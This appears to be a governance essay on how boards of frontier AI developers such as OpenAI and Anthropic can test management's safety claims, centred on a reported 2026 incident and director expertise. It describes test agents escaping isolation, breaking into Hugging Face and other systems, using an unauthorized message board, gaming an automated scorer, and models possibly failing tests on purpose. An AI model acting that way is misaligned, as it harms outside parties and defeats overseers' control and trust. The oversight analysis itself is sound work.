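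Writing down estimates would give directors some of the feedback they otherwise lack. Before discussing a major release, each director could write down a probability, a range and the main reason for it. They should also forecast smaller events whose outcomes they will soon learn, such as how many times the company's agents will gain unauthorized access in the next six months. Ord and colleagues recommend testing risk estimates against smaller, more common disasters. If management expected one case of unauthorized access and there were four, it should probably raise its estimate for a catastrophe too.

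Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting a risk assessment between a team that makes the estimate and a team of devil's advocates. NASA did something similar with the shuttle's software, where a separate group tried to find faults as if it were a demanding customer. Feynman thought this checking system was of the highest quality.

Lawyers may not like a file in which directors estimated a 2% chance of disaster and then approved the release, because it could look terrible in court. But in the Boeing case, the judge treated the lack of records as a sign that the directors hadn't discussed safety at all. A note that explains why the directors accepted the risk, and what would have made them refuse, at least shows that they considered it.

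## Which management claims must directors be able to test?

Directors who write down an estimate before a release will base it mostly on what management told them. Eight of management's claims deserve particular attention. For each, a director can ask what evidence would show it to be false and who could supply that evidence without management's permission.

| Management's claim | Evidence that would refute it | Source independent of management |
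|---|---|---|
| "The model is below the capability threshold." | Testers with better tools or more attempts get it over | UK AISI, METR or another outside tester |
| "Our safeguards hold." | One method that reliably gets past all of them | Outside attackers whom the company pays for each success |
| "The weights are secure." | Attackers in an exercise reach the weights, or nobody notices them trying | A red team that reports to the safety committee |
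| "We followed our framework." | A required step that staff skipped, or took only after the decision | An auditor working from dated records |
| "We understand the incident." | Related activity outside the dates or systems that the investigation covered | The victims' logs, and researchers who search the public internet |
| "Outsiders confirmed our findings." | An agreement that kept the outsiders from examining those findings | The outsiders themselves |
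| "We moved the responsibility without weakening it." | Something the old team could do that nobody can do now | The people who used to do the job |
| "Rivals would build it anyway." | No rival is close, or rivals would wait if the company did | Outside tests of rivals' models |

The last five claims are mostly about what people did or would do, so directors need less knowledge of machine learning to test them than to test the first three. They can still be hard to test because management holds most of the records. All five came up in some form at OpenAI between May and September 2026.

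### "We followed our framework"

After agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other companies, several safety advocates argued that the main model must have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. At that level the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer questions about whether the model met the definition, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*

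Whether the model crossed the threshold depends on how one reads the definition, part of which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought it did on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws it used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its public summary of what happened, doesn't settle the question. The model that OpenAI declared Critical in September was a different one, Astra.

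OpenAI had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattacks. Critics said OpenAI had skipped a safeguard that the framework required against models misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which this model hadn't shown. That may have been a fair reading, but the July model reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI would find it hard to use the same defense again.

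If a director asks only whether the company complied with the framework, management will answer according to its own reading of it. Directors would learn more by requesting a list of the framework's requirements, with the date the company met each one and every place where staff had to interpret the wording. Interpretations staff wrote before a dispute deserve more trust than those they wrote afterwards.

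The director should also ask which framework management means. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models it has released. The main model in the July incident was for internal use only. OpenAI might therefore have broken the older framework while following the newer one, which is the one California law backs with penalties.

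Following a framework also means little if it has no rules for the model in question. The Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. OpenAI declared Astra Critical before finishing that update. It slowed its training in the meantime, which was probably better than carrying on as before, but it was choosing Astra's safeguards after Astra was built, when the pressure to accept weak ones was greatest.

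### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

OpenAI's employees noticed signs of trouble at least three times before agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage | About six weeks |
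| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents under test | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Two weeks |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents had brought down an internal service | Security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7 | Six days |

OpenAI's technical report describes the June alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says nobody understood the wider implications at the time. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and another had traced activity to it in June.

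On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and an accompanying post. The report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post said they "should have". Only "should have" admits a failure, so a director would want to know which wording the company stands by.

Not For Private Gain says the details "strongly suggest" that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's appeal to hindsight seems reasonable for May, when one team saw some odd behavior among a great many test runs. It is less convincing for June 27, when responders had linked the activity to a particular evaluation and decided to let it run.

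OpenAI's staff did not establish that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19.

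OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is an improvement on June 27, when the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. But the post does not cover when staff must tell the directors.

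### What did the safety committee know?

Very little is public about the involvement of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In July, after the breach became public, a spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was conducting its review "with oversight from" the committee. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it didn't know whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier failures.

In a letter to OpenAI dated September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether the company or the board had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and requested answers by September 24. The committee's members should be able to answer the first question from their own records,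 without management's help.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said management hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

But those delays concerned releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July incident. A committee that does most of its work when a release is near may hear nothing about such a model. It needs a separate rule for incidents, such as requiring staff to tell the chair within 24 hours whenever an agent gets internet access it shouldn't have, even if nobody thinks the episode is serious. Under that rule, Kolter would have heard in late May.

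Such a rule would produce many false alarms, and the committee's directors are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Unless the committee has a few staff of its own to sort the reports, management will decide which ones are worth the committee's time.

### What the outside investigators could examine

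METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. Even so, an executive could easily tell a board that the outsiders had confirmed the company's account.

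| Question | Did the investigation cover it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did they reason and work together? | Yes, for about one week |
| How well did OpenAI's safeguards work? | No |
| How far did the agents get into the affected systems? | No |
| Did OpenAI investigate properly? | No |
| Will its planned fixes work? | No |

A board deciding whether to restart testing would mainly need answers to the four questions that the investigators couldn't examine.

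The investigation also covered a narrow period. Greenblatt says virtually all the data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had set. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the period as June 26 to July 13, but Greenblatt is better placed to know what the investigators analyzed. Either way, the investigation left out the May warning and the days after July 13, when agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

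Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Only three people did the work, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, though Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. However, the investigators took no payment and could read the agents' raw reasoning. Greenblatt called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent". Jackson and Ford also credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders in, and their main complaint is that nobody could have forced it to.

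Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" near the end of the investigation, when they received a much more complete dataset. Early reports had said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Guarding the answers better would do little to stop agents with that aim. If the investigators had finished a few days earlier, they might have given OpenAI's directors the wrong idea of what to fix.

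A director who hears that outsiders agree with management should read the terms that set the scope of the outsiders' work, and ask them what they requested but didn't get. After a serious incident, the safety committee could also itself commission the investigation, so that it chooses the investigators and the dates and reads the findings first.

### The September incident

OpenAI's August post described its understanding of the causes as "evolving", and the evidence kept growing. Blumenthal's letter cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

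All the activity OpenAI had previously reported took place by July 20, before its main security improvements. But on September 20, another agent under test got around its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened about a month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It had already paused training for two weeks in late July, and it now paused training of its most advanced models again until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and that its testers had tried again to break the system. Kahn concluded that the earlier improvements had been insufficient.

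The company did respond faster than in July, publishing a report within five days. That may mean it had improved its monitoring, though outsiders can't be sure the monitoring caught everything. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI hadn't responded to Fortune's questions about that when Kahn's article appeared.

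Written forecasts and a stopping rule would have been useful before OpenAI resumed its largest training run on August 28. If staff had predicted that the search of old records would find only a few more incidents, finding dozens would have shown that their explanation was incomplete.

### Did OpenAI weaken its Preparedness team?

OpenAI also changed who assesses catastrophic risks while it was still investigating the July breach. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

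The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the two sides largely agree about the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team, but a director doesn't need to settle this. It is more important to know who can stop a test, who judges a model's risks as a whole, and whether those people have as much staff and computing power as before.

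The company called the change streamlining. The Next Web gives a better argument for it, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner and have more influence over the design. Many security departments have reorganized this way for that reason.

The July incident is some evidence against this argument. People close to the models at OpenAI noticed the problem in May and June, but nobody combined what they had seen. Dividing the risk work could make that more likely to happen again unless somebody, presumably now Jain, has the job of combining what staff notice. Critics also see a pattern, because OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment until 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was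 ignoring safety in favor of shiny products.

The Next Web proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. OpenAI did well by that standard in September, when it announced the pause itself. Micah Carroll, who wrote that OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models, had the title of RSI (recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself) Preparedness Lead, so at least one person with a preparedness title was closely involved. It isn't clear whether Carroll or anyone else in a similar role could have forced a pause that executives opposed.

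A director could find out by asking for every occasion in the past year when risk staff wanted to stop or delay something, and what happened each time. If they got their way less often after July, that would be a warning sign, though a few cases wouldn't prove much. It would also be worth talking, without other managers present, to Dylan Scandinaro, who ran preparedness from February until the change and still works at OpenAI, on the implications of self-improving AI.

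### "Rivals would build it anyway"

In August OpenAI wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". It was urging other companies to prepare. But an executive could use the same prediction to argue against a delay, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing to some security measures unilaterally. The argument combines three factual claims with a moral conclusion:

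1. A rival can soon build a comparable model.
2. It would do so even if this company waited.
3. The result would be about as harmful as if this company had gone ahead too.
4. Therefore this company may go ahead.

Management can support the first claim with outside tests of rivals' models, but it should say how many months "soon" means. If a model is good at finding security flaws, a five-month delay gives software makers time to repair them, even if a rival has a similar model by the end of it.

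The second claim is harder to test because it concerns what rivals would do in a situation that may never have arisen. Jackson and Ford criticized Anthropic for not responding when OpenAI announced its first training pause, although Anthropic had made statements about pausing development. The lack of response gives the claim some support, but a two-week pause is a weak test of whether rivals would join a longer one. The claim can also be self-fulfilling, because if each company uses the others' haste to justify its own, none of them will find out whether the others would have waited.

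The third claim is the easiest to overlook. Suppose two developers each release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

If one company holds back, the chance falls to 1%. Its rival still builds a model, but the company's restraint cuts the total risk by almost half. The claim is much stronger if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model that anyone can download and use without safeguards. A second, well-guarded model might then add very little risk. Management should explain which situation it thinks the company is in.

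Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't automatically follow. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important consideration, George's relation to his own actions. Directors can reasonably disagree about the case, but more information about rivals won't settle it.

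A better version of the argument is that a careful company does some good by staying at the front. It might develop safety methods that others copy, or persuade governments to act. That could justify taking some risk, but this claim needs its own evidence. A director can ask what the company did with its last lead that a less careful rival wouldn't have done.

OpenAI's directors have less freedom here than most, because they must consider only the mission on safety and security and so cannot treat lost sales as a reason to hurry. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, the corporation also adopted the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. A rival's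 lead could therefore be a reason for OpenAI to stop. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still holds to this promise and to explain how it has prepared to keep it.

### Auditors and transparency laws

Directors should soon have another source of evidence. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

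If companies follow that last provision, directors will hear the results directly from auditors instead of relying on executives' summaries. The White House announced the first dates in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI among the six companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
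|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

As of December 6 the commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the wording on the board meeting, which is weaker than the rest. A committee that meets in January may have no audit findings to discuss, but it can still review the auditor's contract. The METR and Redwood investigation suggests that the contract should leave the auditor free to examine past incidents, talk to staff alone, and tell the committee whenever management refuses a request.

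The federal government may also test some models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a June 2026 executive order directed the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a process for developers to submit them voluntarily for review before release. Directors can ask whether management submitted a model and what the reviewers found. In October, the administration's AI task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

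State laws have more force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count. Management therefore has some discretion over what to report, and directors should see the incidents it decided not to report as well as those it did. New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

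These laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order on state AI regulation that set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws, but the proposal was not yet law in July 2026 (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*).

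State officials can demand documents. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face breach, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records. Directors should ask for copies of whatever management sends to regulators and auditors, and compare them with the papers it gave the board about the same events.

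## Which skills do the boards of frontier developers have?

Most of the outside directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have never worked in any of the five competencies. Three of OpenAI's eight have, and none of the four who held seats at Anthropic in early October 2026 had. Both companies have executives who know the technology well, but executives can't provide an independent check on themselves.

In the table below, "Yes" means that the skill was central to a job the director held or to research the director published. "Related" means that the director practiced a similar skill elsewhere, for instance by judging drug trials or building products on other companies' models. Degrees, seats on other boards and service on the board in question don't count. The rule is strict because nearly everyone would get a mark for machine learning if any senior job in technology counted.

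The Anthropic rows are from October 2026. The OpenAI rows show the board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, at the end of 2025, plus Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

| Director | Machine learning | Evaluation evidence | Information security | National security | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, outside directors** | | | | | |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Related | – | – | – | – |
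| Adam D'Angelo | Related | – | – | – | – |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | – | Related | – | – | – |
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Yes | – | – | Related |
| Paul Nakasone | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nicole Seligman | – | – | – | – | – |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | – | Related | Yes |
| **Anthropic, outside directors** | | | | | |
| Reed Hastings | – | – | – | – | – |
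| Chris Liddell | – | – | – | Related | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | – | Related | – | – | – |
| Yasmin Razavi | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Executives on these boards** | | | | | |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Related | – | – | – | – |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) | – | – | – | – | Related |

Of the five skills, information security is the scarcest relative to how often it comes up. Only Nakasone has it, although both companies say the theft of their models could be disastrous.

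Some of the directors marked "Related" may be better prepared than the mark suggests. Desmond-Hellmann developed cancer drugs, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. People who have taken medicines through approval learn to ask how many patients were in the trial, who dropped out, and whether the company picked its measure of success after seeing the results. Those questions are also useful for safety evaluations. But unlike drugs, some models can apparently detect when they are being tested, so even these directors would have something to learn.

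### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's Foundation

Christiano is probably better qualified on technical safety than any other outside director of a frontier developer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the U.S. government at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

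The OpenAI Foundation was unusually direct about why it chose Christiano. It said in its announcement that he takes the possibility of catastrophic risk seriously and has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that the safety committee's job was more challenging than ever.

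He has a vote on the Foundation's board and a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. On the board of OpenAI Group, the corporation that builds and sells the models, he is only an observer without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which overstates his role. Kolter, who chairs the committee, isn't a director of the Group either, though all the other Foundation directors were at the end of 2025. Unless the Group has since added someone, neither of the two machine-learning researchers on OpenAI's boards votes when the Group's board approves a budget or sets the chief executive's pay.

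Keeping Kolter and Christiano off the Group's board makes sense because it gives them less reason to care about sales. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Kolter and Christiano may learn late about decisions that aren't labeled as safety decisions. BP's refinery budgets were like that, and so is a decision about how much computing power the testers get. Observers can hear such proposals and argue against them, but they then have to persuade people who have votes, or use the committee's powers to stop something already under way.

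Christiano also still works for CAISI, as a senior technical adviser, but he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from evaluations of any company's models. This addresses the worry that a government evaluator might favor OpenAI or be hard on its rivals, but the government also loses his help with the work he had been doing.

These recusals apply to his government job and don't limit what he can do at OpenAI, but some difficulties remain. He may know confidential information about rivals' models from earlier evaluations, and presumably can't mention it in OpenAI's boardroom, even to correct an executive's mistake about a rival. If CAISI and OpenAI disagree about whether a model is safe to release, he will be overseeing one side while employed by the other. The other directors should find out in advance which discussions he would have to leave.

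### Anthropic's board and its trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't sit on the company's board, though reports often confuse the two bodies. The trust elects and can remove the "Class T" directors, who fill four of the board's seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in that election.

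The trust has recently chosen directors with senior experience in business and government. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House. Anthropic cited his record of helping organizations get technology, public service and governance right "when the stakes are highest". When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the most regulated industries. Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix. Razavi, a venture investor, held a seat elected by preferred shareholders.

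With Narasimhan's arrival, the trust's appointees became a majority, but only until May, when Jay Kreps, a software founder whom the trust had appointed in 2024, resigned. As loops points out, his seat was still empty on October 7. So for at least four months the trust, which is supposed to control Anthropic's board, had chosen only three of its six sitting directors. Under the company's certificate at the time, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

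Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Neither has worked in machine learning, AI safety or information security. They can ask for outside advice, and Narasimhan, at least, has long experience of judging whether evidence of safety is good enough. But if management told them that a model had failed a sabotage test because it lacked the ability, they would need someone else to suggest that it might have recognized the test and failed on purpose. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano could raise that possibility themselves.

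The chair of Anthropic's board is its president, Daniela Amodei, who also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to be a check on management, but the exemption it creates allowed an executive to join the nominating committee. Her place there may not matter for the four Class T seats if the trustees make up their own minds, but it gives management more influence over the other three, which the founders' votes already control.

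### Does the trust have enough AI safety expertise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks the trust has the wrong people for its purpose. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The membership supports him. The filing says that trustees are intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October there were four:

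- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national-security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

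None of Anthropic's trustees has made a career in AI safety. When the company announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the trustees' collective experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. It did not mention AI safety, which is the first field in its description of the trust.

Anthropic used to have outside specialists in AI risk on both its board and its trust. Christiano was one of the trust's original members in 2023 and left in 2024 to work for the government. Luke Muehlhauser left the board the same year, as Anthropic announced when Kreps joined, to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation where he directed grants on AI governance. Anthropic lost both within a few months and has not replaced either with someone of similar background. OpenAI's board similarly lost outside specialists after November 2023, but it has since recruited Kolter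 and Christiano.

Anthropic argues for a broad range of skills on the grounds that AI will affect much more than AI research. Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, and Shah said of his appointment that the institutions built around AI will matter as much as the technology. Kahn reported that Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom". Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific projects.

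This is a reasonable argument for having an economist and a physicist among five trustees. Bernanke may have experience that AI researchers lack. He saw safeguards fail together in the 2008 financial crisis, and he had misjudged the danger beforehand, telling Congress in March 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. Stubbs has spent decades deciding whether faint signals are real, and Anthropic says he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research when AI models answer the same question differently. He should learn to read an evaluation report sooner than most people.

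The argument is weaker as a reason for having no safety specialist among the trustees, because they advise on AI's risks as well as choosing directors. Generalists could choose directors well by appointing specialists to the board, just as hospital trustees can hire good surgeons without being surgeons themselves. But so far these trustees have mostly appointed other generalists, which seems to me the more serious version of Mowshowitz's complaint.

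Anthropic could answer it fairly easily through new appointments. In October there was one vacancy on the trust and, at least early in the month, one among the Class T directors.

It is also unclear how independently the trustees are selected. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company", for terms of only one year. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in picking the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have no financial stake, which provides some protection.

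### Where founders control the votes

A director's expertise matters less if the person being questioned can replace the director. Companies differ a lot in who can do this.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove all of them | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; the founders have 50.1% of the vote for the other three | November 2026 |
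| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with about 84% of the votes | November 2026 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half of the votes | Mid-2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Mid-2025 |

The SpaceX figure comes from Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*. Musk is also the company's chairman and chief executive. If a SpaceX director with Christiano's knowledge objected to an xAI model, Musk could ignore the objection or replace the director. Such a director could still do some good, since Musk may want to hear about a problem and other people may notice a resignation. But the director couldn't stop the release if Musk was determined to go ahead.

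AI is only one of the businesses that the boards of Alphabet and Meta oversee. In mid-2025, neither board had an outside director who had made a career in machine learning. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, is an eminent computer scientist, but his field is processor design. Meta's board included Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador and National Security Council official.

Anthropic's founders have less power than Musk because they can't vote out the Class T directors on their own. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then try to stop them through its directors. The trust's agreement was still unpublished in early October,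 so outsiders couldn't check how the trust might be amended or dissolved.

Eventually most of Anthropic's founders will leave and their special share will disappear. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used this structure mainly to deter hostile takeovers. It would protect a knowledgeable director who had annoyed shareholders, but also one who did not know how to read an evaluation.

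OpenAI has no founder with a controlling vote, and its Foundation has more legal power over the corporation than any other body in the table. But Altman's return in 2023 showed that legal power isn't always enough to overcome opposition from employees and a major investor.

### What a biography leaves out

Directors' qualifications don't show how many hours they spend on the company. Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. When he joined Anthropic's board, he also served on the boards of the University of Chicago, Harvard Medical School and the American drug industry's trade association. Liddell was a director of a fusion-energy company and the Council on Foreign Relations, and chaired an environmental foundation in New Zealand. Both may use their time efficiently, but they have to oversee safety and risk at a company whose models change every few months. Anthropic could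 publish how often the committee meets and whether it has any staff.

Access is just as hard to judge from outside. Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. Frazier couldn't find an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving the board the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If management makes that decision, even a highly skilled director may first learn of the release from the news, as Helen Toner did with ChatGPT.

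A conflict of interest can also prevent a director from using their expertise. Donald Harrison, an Alphabet executive, was a SpaceX director from 2015 until September 2026. He presumably knew more about the AI business than most of his colleagues, but once SpaceX owned xAI, he was working for one of xAI's main competitors and would have had to stay out of many discussions about its models. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* reports that he left without any disagreement with the company.

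Willingness to object is the hardest thing to find in a biography, and formal independence is a poor guide to it. A director described as independent in a filing has passed a test about jobs and money, which doesn't cover friendship. In June, SpaceX appointed the venture capitalist Roelof Botha as an independent director (Gibson, 2026, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*). Musk had recruited him to PayPal in 2000. Sequoia Capital, which Botha used to lead, has invested in SpaceX and two of Musk's other companies and helped pay for Musk's purchase of Twitter (凤凰网科技, 2026, *SpaceX扩大董事会*). These ties don't prove that Botha would go easy on Musk, and an old friend can sometimes say things that a stranger can't.

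The evidence for Christiano is slightly better. In November he publicly warned about an AI takeover, which can't have been convenient for the company. That is a good sign, though it is easier to say this to an interviewer than to tell seven colleagues that next week's launch should wait.

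## Is one technical director enough?

If Christiano did argue for a delay, at least one colleague, Kolter, could follow the technical details. Most boards with an AI expert have only one, according to *Enhancing AI Governance*, a study of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood for the index provider MSCI. The share of these companies with an AI expert on the board rose from 15% at the end of 2021 to 25% in June 2025.

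### The case for a single expert

Good candidates are rare. Tufford and colleagues counted 286 AI experts among 14,528 directors, about 2%, and their definition of an expert included anyone with relevant professional or academic experience. Far fewer people could judge whether a sabotage test is good, and many of them work for a frontier developer. A company that insists on three such directors may have to accept weak candidates.

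A board also has to oversee finance, legal risk and the choice of the next chief executive, and each seat given to a specialist leaves less room for directors with those other skills. For *Specialist Directors*, Shapira and Nili (2024) interviewed people who choose directors for large companies. One complained that companies under pressure to add a particular skill were appointing people who had "never been on a board before", and also worried about specialists so absorbed in their own subject that "they can't see the forest for the trees". Shapira and Nili also cite research in which boards with a wider mix of skills did no better than others, perhaps because their members had too little common ground.

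One expert may also be enough for the most important technical work. That person can sit down with the testers, ask to see the failed runs and notice an evasive answer. The other directors then only have to trust a colleague who is independent of management. Having one expert also makes it clear who is responsible. If four directors half-understand evaluations, each may assume that one of the others has asked about elicitation. The Chemical Safety Board recommended a single process-safety expert for BP's board.

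### What can go wrong with one expert

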